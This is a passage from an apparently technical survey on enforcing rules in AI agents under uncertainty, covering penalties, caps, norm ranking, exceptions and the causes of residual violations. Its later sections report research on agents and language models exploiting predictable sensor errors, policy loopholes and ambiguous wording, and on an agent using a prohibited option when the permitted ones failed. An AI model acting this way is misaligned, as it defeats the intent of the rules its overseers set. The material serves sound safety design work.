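Moral philosophers have the same difficulty with absolutism, the view that some acts are wrong whatever good they would do. Elizabeth Anscombe, for instance, held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish somebody for a crime they did not commit. But courts are never completely certain of guilt. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Smith (2006) argue that absolutists cannot deal with such cases.

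Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three rules an absolutist could adopt:

- **Forbid any risk of a violation.** Almost every act carries some risk, so this forbids almost everything, including any criminal trial that could end in punishment.
- **Forbid only certain violations.** Almost nothing is certain, so the prohibition almost never applies.
- **Forbid any risk above a threshold.** This is a violation cap for a single act.

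Most of the debate is about the threshold. One objection is that any number is arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* asks what could justify a limit of 0.1% instead of 0.2%.

Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, derives a threshold from a principle of rational choice called stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Suppose you have a ticket to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. If keeping a promise outranks any pleasure and breaking one is worse than any boredom, painting dominates going to the game when the probability that you promised is at least 50%. This threshold is no longer arbitrary, but it is very lax. A judge could convict somebody with a 49% chance of being innocent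 unless another principle forbids it, which Tarsney allows is possible.

The other main objection is that small risks add up. Jackson and Smith imagine two skiers, each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can stop a skier only by shooting them. Your moral theory requires you to kill deliberate attackers in defence of others, but absolutely forbids killing anyone who causes the danger unknowingly. Suppose the threshold is 10% and each skier has an 8% chance of being innocent. You may shoot the first and you may shoot the second, but the chance that at least one is innocent is 15.4%, so you may not shoot both.

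An absolutist could apply the threshold to a whole series of acts. Huemer replies that no large justice system could then operate. Suppose the threshold is 1% and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is at most 0.001%. If every case were at that limit, a million convictions would include about ten innocent people.

The robot has a similar problem if its 1% cap covers a day instead of a trip. Ten trips on route C use up the allowance, so the cap forbids an eleventh, although it is no riskier than the first. Two robots with separate caps could make 20 trips between them, and the ward would face twice the risk. Huemer finds such a result absurd in a court, where the proof needed for a conviction would depend on which cases the jurors had heard before. A daily cap may be a sensible way for a hospital to budget for risk, provided it covers all the robots together.

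Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, apply the threshold to each person separately. This permits shooting both skiers, because neither has more than an 8% chance of being killed while innocent. Huemer replies with a case in which a soldier can end a war in two ways, both of which save far more lives than they take. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. With a threshold of 10% per person, the rule forbids shooting the brother but permits destroying the city, because each person in the ten cities has only a 10% chance of being killed.

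Barrington, writing about AI systems, proposes rounding the expected violations instead. The agent rounds the figure for each option, picks the option with the lowest result and breaks ties by expected value. If the robot rounds to the nearest percentage point, Route B still counts as 5%, but Route C and the dock both count as zero, so the robot takes Route C. Because the agent rounds the expected harm and not the probability, a small chance of killing a billion people isn't rounded to zero. To stop an agent from splitting one large risk into many small ones, Barrington suggests rounding more finely as the agent takes more risks.

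With rounding, an agent may be required to do something that would be wrong whichever way the facts turned out. Barrington accepts this strange consequence. In one example, Ronnie points a revolver with 100 chambers, one of them loaded, at Amber. If the loaded chamber is in line with the barrel, firing will kill her but save many other people. If not, firing will only frighten her. Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives, so he ought not to fire whichever chamber is in line. Yet if a 1% risk of killing her is rounded to zero, he ought to fire because of the expected benefit of saving so many people.

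A very large penalty can also represent an absolute prohibition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version in which saving any number of lives is worth at most 100 points and killing an innocent person subtracts 1,000. An act that is certain to kill an innocent person is then never permitted, but an act with up to a 10% risk of killing one can be. The robot's penalty limits its risk in the same way. The difficulty in ethics is that each additional life has to count for less as the total approaches the limit.

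Tarsney prefers to judge each choice separately, which permits shooting both skiers. Awkwardly, if a single bullet would hit both, this approach permits shooting only if you could also have shot them one at a time. Tarsney still considers it the least bad option for absolutists because of the following argument. If one person may take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten, a thousand people may each take that risk, and so may one person a thousand times, or all at once by pressing a single button. At least one innocent death is then almost certain. It seems a small step from there to killing ten known people to save 10,000, which absolutism forbids.

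### Choosing between removal, a penalty and a cap

| Method | When it fits | What the designer must supply | What the hospital robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | A safe way to do the task exists, or doing nothing is acceptable | A complete list of what each action can lead to | It stays in the dock and earns 0. |
| Penalty | The designer can put a price on violations, or has no model of the surroundings | The size of the penalty and a signal for each violation | With a penalty of 100, it takes Route C and earns 5, with a risk of 0.1%. |
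| Cap | Some risk is unavoidable and somebody can say how much is acceptable | The limit, the period and people it covers, and a good estimate of the risk | With a cap of 1%, it takes Route C and earns 5, or mixes Routes B and C and earns 5.55, with a risk of 1%. |

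## Handling conflicts, exceptions and violations that have already happened

If the ward rule is the hospital robot's only norm, the robot can comply by staying in the dock. But suppose it must also deliver a blood sample before the cold pack warms up, and the only open route leads through the ward. Then every plan breaks one of the two rules. Deleting all forbidden plans would leave the robot with no plan, so the designer has to specify which violation is worse.

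### Ranking the norms

One solution is to rank the norms strictly by importance. The agent keeps only the policies with the fewest expected violations of the most important norm. From those, it keeps the ones with the fewest expected violations of the second norm, and so on, considering the task reward last. Neufeld and colleagues prove that at least one policy always remains, even when the norms conflict.

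In the travelling merchant example, the merchant must now reach the market before sunset as well as stay out of areas where bandits attack. Every route to the market passes through at least one dangerous area. If avoiding danger is the only norm, the merchant circles near its home until the run times out. If the sunset norm ranks first, the merchant goes through the first dangerous area and reaches the market in time. It still avoids a second dangerous area, although the route through it offers more resources.

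According to the linear program described earlier, the smallest penalties that produce this path are 15.5 for missing the market and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. Missing the market has the smaller penalty even though it violates the more important norm. A similar choice for the hospital robot shows how this can happen.

| Choice | Reward | Late samples | Ward violations |
|---|---|---|---|
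| Stay in the dock | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cross one ward to the laboratory | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Cross two wards and make an extra delivery | 50 | 0 | 2 |

If punctual delivery ranks first, the robot should cross one ward. To keep it out of the second ward, the ward penalty must exceed 40, the value of the extra delivery. The reward of 10 for the first delivery offsets part of that penalty, so crossing one ward is worth about 10 − 40 = −30. A lateness penalty just above 30 is therefore enough to get the robot out of the dock.

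The size of a penalty therefore doesn't show how important the norm is. The penalties also produce the right ranking only for the rewards used to calculate them. If the first delivery becomes worth 5 instead of 10, crossing one ward is worth about −35 and staying in the dock about −30. The robot then stays and breaks the top-ranked norm, so the designer has to recalculate the penalties when the task changes.

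### Loosening the ranking

A strict ranking keeps the self-driving car in its garage, which is why Neufeld and colleagues introduced the parameter b in 2026. Their full score for a policy is

score = task score / highest possible task score + Σ b^rank × share of possible violations avoided.

More important norms have higher ranks, and two norms can share a rank. A 1983 proof shows that a large enough b reproduces the strict ranking exactly, but Neufeld and colleagues deliberately choose a smaller value.

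Two of their Pac-Man agents show the effect of b. The higher norm requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points. The lower norm permits eating the blue ghost but forbids eating the orange one, which Pac-Man can eat at most twice per game.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Games in which it breaks the higher norm | 4.8% | 7.8% |
| Orange ghosts eaten per game | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Norm score with b = 10 | 103.2 | 102.0 |
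| Norm score with b = 3 | 10.97 | 11.22 |

Agent 2 does slightly worse on the higher norm but eats 87% fewer forbidden ghosts. The agents' task scores are almost equal, so which is better depends on how well they follow the norms. Agent 1 is better when b is above about 6, and Agent 2 is better when b is lower.

The designer still has to choose b, and its effect depends on how many violations are possible. If the maze allowed Pac-Man to eat the orange ghost four times, each forbidden ghost would count half as much, and Agent 1 would win at any b above about 3.

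Another way to loosen a ranking is to set a threshold on the top objective. Options that meet the threshold count as equal on that objective and are compared on the next one. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* compares this method with simple weighting in Pac-Man and finds that both lead to the same policy. The test balanced a single ethical objective against the game score, so it did not rank norms against each other.

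When norms conflict, a raw count of violations can mislead because some violations are unavoidable. In another test by Neufeld and colleagues, the higher norm again required the agent to eat a ghost before a deadline, but the lower norm forbade eating any ghosts. An agent that obeys the higher norm must therefore break the lower one once per game. The better of the two learning algorithms ate an average of 1.03 ghosts per game and missed the deadline in 3.6% of games. It broke the lower norm unnecessarily when it ate more than one ghost (5.6% of games) or ate a ghost but still missed the deadline (1.6%). The other algorithm missed the deadline in 41% of games and won only 18%.

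### After the agent has broken a norm

A standard example of a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies only after another violation, comes from rules about holiday cottages:

- There must be no fence.
- If there is a fence, it must be white.
- If the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence.

The second rule, that any fence must be white, is a contrary-to-duty obligation. The third is an exception, so a fence of any colour by the sea breaks no rule. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, warn against treating a contrary-to-duty obligation as an exception. An inland owner with a white fence has broken one rule, and one with a brown fence has broken two. If a programmer writes the second rule as "there may be a fence if it is white", the owner of the white fence has broken no rule and so has no reason to take the fence down.

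Methods that only maximise the probability of full compliance cannot handle contrary-to-duty obligations. These methods join all the norms into one formula and look for the policy most likely to satisfy it. Once the inland owner has built a fence, the probability of satisfying the formula is zero whatever the owner does next, so a white fence scores the same as a brown one. A requirement such as "comply with probability at least 0.99" has the same problem, because no action can meet it after the first violation.

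Neufeld and colleagues avoid the problem by giving each norm its own penalty. In their test, the merchant must stay out of dangerous areas, but if bandits attack it there, it must give up its goods. The violation specification for the second norm is

♢(danger ∧ attacked ∧ ¬unload).

In this test, a game setting forces the merchant to keep moving towards the market, so it cannot avoid the first dangerous area. When the bandits attack, it could fight them off and keep its goods, but it unloads them instead and then goes round the second dangerous area. The penalties of 2.9 and 67.7 mentioned earlier are for violating these two norms. The penalty for failing to unload has to be large because the merchant loses its goods by unloading, and the game also deducts points for unloading anywhere except the market.

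The method also works with neural networks. In Pac-Man, Neufeld and colleagues added a norm that requires the player to stand still for one turn after eating a ghost. Agents trained without norms broke it about 3.4 times per game. With the penalties, one algorithm never broke it and the other broke it about once in 300 games. Both still ate roughly one ghost per game to satisfy the higher-priority norm.

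### Paying to suspend a norm

In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz let the agent suspend a norm at a cost. Each norm has a weight and an automaton that tracks it. The method works as follows:

1. At every step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and decides for each norm whether to keep it or suspend it.
2. If the agent suspends a norm, it pays the norm's weight, and the automaton stays in its present state as if the step had not happened.
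3. The agent looks for the policy with the lowest expected violation cost, which is the sum of γᵗ × the weights of the norms it suspends at each step t.
4. After each step, the agent works out again which past suspensions would account for its history at the lowest cost. An unlucky outcome therefore doesn't leave it without guidance.

They test the method on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot with four norms:

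| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all the rooms clean | 1 |
| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Do not get damaged | 200 |
| Do not injure people or let them come to harm | 40,000 |

The robot cannot always obey even the first norm, because it has to recharge and a person keeps making messes. A method that maximised the probability of full compliance would therefore give every policy the same score. With the weighted costs, the robot cleans for as long as it can and suspends the norm while it recharges, because it could never clean again if its battery went flat.

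In a second scenario, the robot finds a puddle that would damage it but will evaporate in three steps. With γ = 0.99, the penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99², or about 2.97, and the penalty for vacuuming the puddle is 200. The robot waits and cleans any messes in the other room in the meantime.

A third scenario replaces the puddle with broken glass. A person in the next room has a 12.5% chance of walking in at each step, so leaving the glass for one step carries an expected penalty of 1 + 0.125 × 40,000, or 5,001. Vacuuming it damages the robot but carries a penalty of only 200, so the robot vacuums it.

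In the last scenario, the robot can warn the person about the glass, but the person is on the phone. The robot needs one step to reach them, and there is an 80% chance that they will still be talking when it arrives. The expected penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8, or 3.96. The penalty for leaving the glass on the floor forever is 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. The total of 103.96 is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass.

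This last result depends on the discount factor as much as on the weights. With γ = 0.999, leaving the glass forever would add up to a penalty of 1,000, so the robot would vacuum it instead. A designer who changes the discount factor to help the robot plan further ahead would also change which norm it breaks.

The method needs a complete model of the environment, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of norms. With ten norms, the agent has 1,024 combinations of "keep" and "suspend" to consider for every ordinary action.

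### Severity levels

Weighted penalties also allow many small violations to outweigh a serious one. Ignoring discounting, damaging the vacuum robot 200 times carries the same total penalty as injuring one person. Gasparini, Norman and Kollingbaum (2017), in *Severity-sensitive norm-governed multi-agent planning*, object to adding up violations in this way. They point out that criminal law separates felonies from misdemeanours, and that under security classifications, revealing one secret document is worse than revealing any number of restricted ones.

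Their alternative is to sort violations into levels. In their example, a drone, a helicopter and sometimes a patrol boat guard a harbour under five norms:

1. A drone must always monitor the restricted area.
2. If no drone is monitoring it, a helicopter must do so.
3. At least one of the team must intercept any unauthorised boat that they detect.
4. If nobody intercepts the boat, somebody must report it to headquarters.
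5. Drones must not reveal their location.

The second and fourth norms are contrary-to-duty obligations. The designer ranks violations by seriousness instead of giving the norms numerical weights. Here, violations of norms 3 and 4 are the most serious, followed by norm 2, then norms 1 and 5.

A program then compares all possible situations. Situation A is better than B if B violates at least one norm that A respects, and every norm that only A violates is less serious than some norm that only B violates. This sorts the situations into 15 levels, with level 1 the best. If a drone intercepts a boat while the helicopter monitors the area, the team violates norms 1 and 5, which puts it at level 3. If the drone keeps monitoring and the team only reports the boat, the team is at level 6, even though it violates only norm 3.

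The team also has to compare sequences of situations. Gasparini and colleagues give three:

| Sequence | Level at each step | Sum of levels |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 6, 1 | 8 |
| Second | 4, 4, 1 | 9 |
| Third | 4, 3, 3 | 10 |

A planner that minimises the sum picks the first sequence, which contains the worst situation. Gasparini and colleagues compare the number of steps at the worst level first and use the next level only to break ties. This method ranks the third sequence best and the first worst.

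Each member of the team sees only part of the harbour and acts on its own observations, so a planner works out their policies together in advance. In simulations with two or three agents and two or three unauthorised boats, these policies did far better than random ones. In the largest case, the paper's two shortcuts cut planning time from 7,609 to 3,236 seconds with no significant loss of quality.

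Levels have the same problem as strict ranking, because the planner will accept many lesser violations to slightly reduce the expected number of steps at the worst level. Gasparini and colleagues also note that if two norms are equally serious, breaking both at once can put the team at a worse level than breaking them one after the other. The planner then prefers to spread the violations out, even if the harm is the same.

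A designer can also give each norm both a level and a weight, as in the solver Hatschka and colleagues use. A norm at a higher level always overrides those below it, and within a level the weights add up. Taking your child to hospital in an emergency, for example, belongs at a higher level than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner. But if three smaller duties together matter as much as one larger duty, all four can share a level, with a weight of 1 for each small duty and 3 for the large one.

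### Exceptions as payments

An agent trained with penalties needs some way to recognise exceptions. Neufeld and colleagues treat an exception as a reward that cancels the penalty. In their test, a norm forbids a merchant agent from taking wood, with a penalty of 88.1. From the fifteenth step onwards, an exception permits it to take wood if it is carrying none. When the exception applies, the merchant loses 88.1 for breaking the norm and gets 88.1 back.

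The merchant walks past the first tree because the exception is not yet in force. It takes wood from the second tree and obeys the prohibition after that.

The two amounts have to match. If the payment were 100, the merchant would earn 11.9 each time it used the exception, and might look for chances to use it. If it were 50, the merchant would still lose 38.1 for doing something it was allowed to do.

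Because the agent learns a separate value function for each norm, a designer can suspend a norm by setting its weight to zero. The designer may then have to recalculate the other penalties, but can skip the slowest part of the calculation.

### A siren that licenses crossing a solid line

*Normative active inference* (Constant, Albarracin and Friston, 2025) handles exceptions by making the agent's preferences depend on the legal context. The paper compares this to someone who prefers ice cream in summer and hot chocolate in winter. The person's tastes stay the same, and the season determines which one applies.

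Active inference is a theory from neuroscience that researchers also use to build artificial agents. The agent has a model of how hidden causes, such as an emergency, produce what it observes, such as a siren. It infers the causes from its observations and then chooses the actions with the lowest expected free energy, which is the sum of two parts:

- **Risk** measures how far the outcomes that the agent predicts differ from those it prefers.
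- **Ambiguity** measures how uncertain its observations would be even if it knew the hidden causes.

In the simulation, a self-driving car in the left lane must decide whether to move right. Normally it may cross a dashed line but not a solid one. If there is an emergency vehicle with a siren, the car may cross either. Other drivers honk if it crosses a solid line, even in an emergency.

The car always has a preference against honking. Its preference for reaching the right lane is mild in normal traffic and much stronger in an emergency. Constant and colleagues ran seven conditions, each with ten decisions.

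| Condition | Line | Emergency | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solid | No | It stays in its lane. |
| 2 | Solid | Yes | It crosses, despite the honking. |
| 3 | Dashed | No | It crosses. |
| 4 | Dashed | Yes | It crosses, with growing confidence. |
| 5 | Solid, then dashed | No | It waits for the dashed line and then crosses. |
| 6 | Solid, then dashed | Yes | It crosses the solid line soon after hearing the siren. |
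| 7 | Solid, then dashed | Starts partway through | It behaves much as in condition 6, but stays uncertain for slightly longer. |

The car behaved sensibly in all seven, but Constant and colleagues had set its preferences by hand to illustrate the idea. They suggest that a car could learn its preferences from how people drive locally, but they did not test this.

The simulation also represents the exception differently from the law. Under a legal exception, the car does nothing wrong by crossing the solid line, whereas in the simulation crossing carries the same penalty as before and the siren only makes the right lane more attractive. Because this is a weighted trade-off, the car would stay in front of the ambulance if the penalty for honking were large enough.

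The car also has to infer whether there is an emergency, which it initially gives a probability of 12.5%. Its model puts the chance of hearing a siren at 87.5% in an emergency and 12.5% otherwise. By Bayes' rule, hearing a siren once raises the probability of an emergency to 50%, and hearing one again raises it to 87.5% if the situation hasn't changed. A false siren would have the same effect. Constant and colleagues plot the car's behaviour in individual runs but do not measure how often it crosses a solid line without a real emergency.

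*Agentic rulebooks using active inference* (Constant, Albarracin and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that can override the ranking of its rules. The ranking comes from a rulebook, a format developed for automated vehicles that lists rules in order of priority. The paper's example is a thermostat with one rule against using energy when the price is high and another for keeping the house at the owner's chosen temperature. These rules conflict on a cold morning with high prices. With a fixed ranking, the same rule wins every morning, even in extreme weather. The paper's thermostat follows the ranking when it is confident about the conditions and can override it when it is not. This makes it more flexible, but the owner can no longer tell from the ranking alone which rule it will follow.

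## Why violations remain possible after enforcement

A robot can still enter the ward even if the hospital chooses the right penalty, ranks its norms sensibly and allows for exceptions. This has seven main causes, some of which affect only one of the two methods.

| Cause | Does it affect removal? | Does it affect penalties? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in the world | Yes, unless the designer deletes every risky plan | Yes |
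| A penalty smaller than the gain | No | Yes |
| Choosing by sampling | No, because the agent cannot sample a deleted plan | Yes |
| Mislabelled states | Yes | Yes |
| A wrong model of consequences | Yes | Only if the agent plans or trains with a model |
| Incomplete learning | Only if the agent has to learn what to delete | Yes |
| Harmful routes that the rule does not cover | Yes | Yes |

### Chance in the world

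Route C has a 0.1% risk of a violation on each trip, and the robot cannot lower it by choosing more carefully. Over 1,000 independent trips, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The chance of two or more is about 26%. To keep the chance of any violation below 5%, the hospital would need a route about 20 times safer than Route C.

Violations of this kind continue at a steady rate no matter how long the robot trains. Raising the penalty from 100 to 4,000 makes no difference, because the robot already takes Route C. Removing plans helps only if the designer removes Route C too. Otherwise the hospital has to send the robot on fewer trips or change the building, for example by locking the doors to the ward.

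### A penalty smaller than the gain

A penalty of 100 keeps the robot on Route C on an ordinary day, but not when an urgent delivery makes Route B worth much more. A penalty that looks large enough can also fail because discounting and imperfect detection reduce its effect on the robot's choice.

A designer can recognise this cause if the robot breaks the rule more often when it has more to gain, and stops when the penalty rises. To fix it, the designer can recalculate the penalty whenever the task changes, or use a violation cap. Removal avoids the problem because a deleted route remains unavailable however large its reward.

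### Choosing by sampling

Some agents don't always take the best option. They choose at random, giving better options a higher probability. A common formula is the softmax, which makes the probability of each option proportional to

exp(value / T),

where T, the temperature, controls how random the choice is. Constant and colleagues use a softmax to set their self-driving car's initial probabilities for its plans, and they aim for lawful behaviour "more often than not". One of the two algorithms in the Pac-Man tests by Neufeld and colleagues also learns a probability for each action.

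With a penalty of 100 and a temperature of 1, the hospital robot would behave like this:

| Choice | Value | Share of trips | Violations, as a share of all trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | −90 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| Route B | 3 | 12.9% | 0.646% |
| Route C | 4.9 | 86.4% | 0.086% |
| Stay | 0 | 0.6% | 0% |

The total violation rate is about 0.73%, compared with 0.1% for a robot that always takes the best option. Most of the violations come from Route B, which the robot takes on one trip in eight even though it assigns Route C a higher value.

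The violation rate depends on the number of bad options as well as their value. If the robot could choose among ten slightly different versions of Route B, each worth 3, it would take one of them on about 60% of trips, and the violation rate would rise to 3%.

Halving the temperature in the original example cuts the rate to about 0.2%. Raising the penalty to 1,000, which makes Route B worth −42, brings the rate just below 0.1%, as does deleting Route B. The designer can also let the robot sample during training, when it needs to explore, and make it take the best option afterwards.

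### Mislabelled states

Suppose a filter permits only Route C, but on 2% of trips it fails to recognise the ward. The robot then takes Route A, because that route earns the most. The overall violation rate is

0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 1 ≈ 2.1%.

The labelling errors cause about 95% of these violations. Halving those errors would cut the total to 1.1%, while halving the risk of Route C would barely change it.

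Random errors do less damage under a penalty. If the robot escapes the penalty on 2% of its visits to the ward and cannot predict which ones, Route A still loses it 98 points on average, so it takes Route C. A designer can therefore combine the two methods, so that if the filter fails to recognise the ward, the expected penalty still gives the robot a reason to stay out.

This protection disappears if the robot can predict the errors. If the camera never recognises the ward at night, a learning agent will discover that night-time visits are not penalised. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) found that simple methods tended to exploit errors in their own models of what the labels should be, which led to failed tasks and unsafe behaviour.

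Checking twice may not help either. Two checks would both miss the ward on only 0.04% of trips if they failed independently, but Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* that repeated errors by the same model are usually correlated. In their example, a mining robot believes a square has a 60% chance of containing gold, when it contains worthless iron pyrite. If the robot treated five digs there as independent, it would become 99% sure it had found gold. A second check is more useful if it relies on something different, such as a radio beacon in the doorway.

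A sensor can also report the ward when the robot is somewhere else. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) calculate the effect of such errors in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, using a sensor that is right 99% of the time, whether or not the object is present. In an office with 108 squares and two coffee machines, only about 65% of the sensor's detections are correct, because any of the 106 squares without a machine can set it off. These false alarms don't cause violations directly, but they block useful actions. If a designer makes the sensor less sensitive to avoid them, it will miss more real cases.

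### A wrong model of consequences

A filter can guard against only the risks that its model contains. If the designer's model leaves out the 0.1% risk on Route C, the backward calculation keeps the route and treats it as risk-free. A violation that follows an approved action, even though every label was correct, is a sign that the model left out a risk.

Most shields assume that the designer knows the probabilities that matter for safety. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) says this requirement is "seldom met in practice". A designer can estimate the probabilities from experience, but experience alone cannot show that something never happens. After 1,000 trips without a violation, the paper's 95% confidence interval still includes risks of up to 0.37%, almost four times the true risk of Route C.

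A common workaround is to assume that every possible outcome has some minimum probability. If that minimum were 1%, 1,000 uneventful trips would practically rule out a hidden risk. But the assumption fails for Route C, whose risk is below the minimum.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead give each probability a range and build the shield for the worst values in it. They tested this in three simulated environments, including Pac-Man, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. With small and moderate samples, shields built on single best estimates often missed the required level of safety. Shields built on ranges met it, but agents using them earned less reward until more data was available. With too few samples, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the requirement.

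An agent can learn from penalties without a model, but if it trains in a simulator, it will not learn about dangers the simulator leaves out.

### Incomplete learning

A reinforcement learner can also misjudge a route that it has tried too few times. If the robot tries Route B 20 times, there is a 36% chance that nobody pushes it into the ward. It would then value the route at 8 instead of 3 and prefer it to Route C. After 100 tries, the chance of this mistake is 0.6%.

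Violations from this cause usually become rarer with more training, and their frequency varies between agents with the same penalties. In the Pac-Man tests, 2.5 million training steps were enough for the rule against eating ghosts, but agents with conflicting rules needed about 20 million. Another rule required agents to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points. Among agents that learned this rule from screen images, the best one broke it about half as often as the average.

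More training may not help if the agent cannot distinguish permitted actions from forbidden ones. In the game, edible ghosts turn very pale shades of orange and blue. Agents that learned from images ate the forbidden orange ghost about twice as often as agents that received the ghosts' positions and other facts directly. The penalties were based on correct labels, but the neural network had trouble telling the colours apart.

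Unlike a filter written by hand, one learned from demonstrations depends on what the agent has learned, and it can permit too much or too little if the demonstrations are poor.

### Harmful routes that the rule does not cover

Suppose there is also a Route E, which earns 9 and runs through an isolation room beside the ward. It exposes patients to the same danger, but the room is separate on the hospital's map and the rule doesn't mention it. The filter permits the route and no penalty applies, so the robot takes it on every trip and the hospital records no violations.

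Without enforcement, the robot would have taken Route A, which earns 10. Blocking Route A makes Route E the best choice, and a larger penalty for entering the ward doesn't change that.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on software agents, calls this problem the requirement gap and distinguishes it from the model gap, where the designer is wrong about the environment. Both gaps are much older than AI, but the paper argues that agents make them more dangerous because agents search systematically for omissions and work far faster than people.

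An agent can often reach the forbidden result through permitted steps. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes an airline policy that forbids changing a basic economy booking but doesn't specify whether an agent may cancel the booking and make a new one. The paper treats such cases as flaws in the policy, which evaluators may mistake for errors by the agent.

Ambiguous words leave similar gaps. In one scenario from *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025), a model has the goal of keeping as many gold rings as possible, and a user asks it for "some" of them. The model can technically comply by handing over one ring. To test for this kind of exploitation, the paper reverses the incentives in some scenarios, because a model that is exploiting a loophole will change its reading of the same sentence to suit its goal.

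In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested how easily a model can find gaps in real rules. They took 32 sets of regulations with loopholes that the authorities had later closed, removed the corrections and built a simulation of each. They then trained a language model to score well under the original rules, without asking it to look for loopholes. Whenever it found one, they added a rule against it, and plans that broke an added rule earned nothing.

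The trained model rediscovered 61% of the historical loopholes, compared with 54% for the same model without the training when it could try the same number of plans. Some of the loopholes may have been in the model's pretraining data, since they are public. Each added rule pushed the search towards subtler loopholes, and larger penalties slowed the search without stopping it.

A designer can make gaps less likely by forbidding the result instead of one way of reaching it. The airline could forbid any sequence of steps that leaves a basic economy passenger on a different flight. The designer can also list what the agent may do and block everything else, though this also blocks harmless actions that nobody thought to list. Liu and colleagues suggest using the search to find loopholes before anyone relies on the rules.

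### When a violation is impossible

Suppose the agent starts outside U, the set of unsafe states found by the backward calculation, and a filter deletes every action that could lead into it. A violation of the written rule is then impossible if four conditions hold:

1. The model includes every possible outcome of every action.
2. The labels are correct in every state the agent can reach.
3. The agent cannot bypass the filter.
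4. A permitted action always exists.

When a safe option exists, a penalty can achieve the same result, but only if the penalty is large enough and the agent has learned the correct values and always takes the best option.

Even a perfect filter guarantees only that the agent obeys the rule as written, so the robot could still take Route E. Without Route E, it would have to stay in the dock.

Published guarantees often do not rule out violations entirely. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the probability of a violation stays below a chosen limit, and in their experiments this guarantee holds with 95% confidence.

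### How often real settings meet the conditions

A chess program can meet all four conditions because it defines the board, the moves and their results. Robots and vehicles operate in a world their designers did not define, so they have to rely on sensors and on models of that world.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) measures how much sensor errors matter. One test simulates an aircraft that uses a camera to stay near the centre line of a runway. Given the aircraft's true position, the filter would permit only actions certain to keep the aircraft within its limits. But the filter received only position estimates, whose error rates came from real data on camera-based taxiing.

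Scarbro and Mangal tested three filters that estimated the aircraft's position from the history of observations, each with the setting that gave it the fewest failures. The aircraft still left its limits in 25.5% to 37.5% of runs, although each run had only 20 steps. The filter with the fewest failures also got stuck in another 21.5% of runs because it blocked every action, so the aircraft completed only 53% of runs safely.

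Results were much better when the observations almost identified the true state. In a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, every filter that could be tested kept 97% to 99% of runs safe. These runs lasted only 15 steps, so even this low failure rate would add up over a longer period.

Their formal guarantee also weakens over time. It says that the probability of staying safe for H steps is at least

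(βγ)ᴴ,

where β is the required probability that an action is one the filter would permit if it knew the true state, and γ is the minimum probability that such an action keeps the system safe. With β = 0.95 and γ = 1, the guarantee for 20 steps is only 36%. To guarantee 99%, β would have to be about 0.9995.

The fourth condition can fail even when the labels are perfect. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) notes that shields can lead an agent into states where they permit nothing. The backward calculation prevents this when the agent knows its true state, but the problem returns when the agent is uncertain. Suppose the robot can't tell which of two corridors it is in. Turning left is safe in the first but leads into the ward in the second, and turning right is safe only in the second. A filter that requires 95% certainty that a turn is safe blocks both. In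 an obstacle-avoidance test where the agent received only three kinds of observation, the strictest filter that Scarbro and Mangal tested cut failures to 6% but left the agent stuck in 80% of runs.

Software agents can fail the third and fourth conditions together when their rules are only written instructions. *No Attack Required* (2026) examines agent skills, which are packages of instructions for particular tasks. One skill prohibited a risky option for installing software and listed approved alternatives, but all the alternatives failed on the test system, and the agent used the prohibited option. The paper reports that a language model reading the instructions often missed defects like this one, which became apparent only when an agent followed the instructions.

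## Testing whether the agent complies

A designer can rarely prove that a robot will never enter the ward, so somebody usually has to run it, count the violations and infer from the count how the robot will behave on untested trips.

### What to measure

The basic measure is how many violations the agent commits per run, compared with how many it commits without the rule. The comparison is needed because some agents seldom break the rule anyway. In their 2022 tests of the normative supervisor, Neufeld and colleagues included a Pac-Man agent that avoided all ghosts because its training did not distinguish edible ghosts from dangerous ones. It ate 0.067 ghosts per game with no rule and 0.02 with the supervisor. For an agent that hunted ghosts, the supervisor cut the figure from 1.74 to 0.043, which is much stronger evidence that it works.

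The tester should count violations from what actually happened, because the enforcement program's record can miss some. In one game where Pac-Man was forbidden to eat the ghost, the two moved onto a power pellet at the same moment. The game made the ghost edible before it resolved the collision, so Pac-Man ate the ghost. The enforcement program logged no violation, because the move had broken no rule when Pac-Man chose it.

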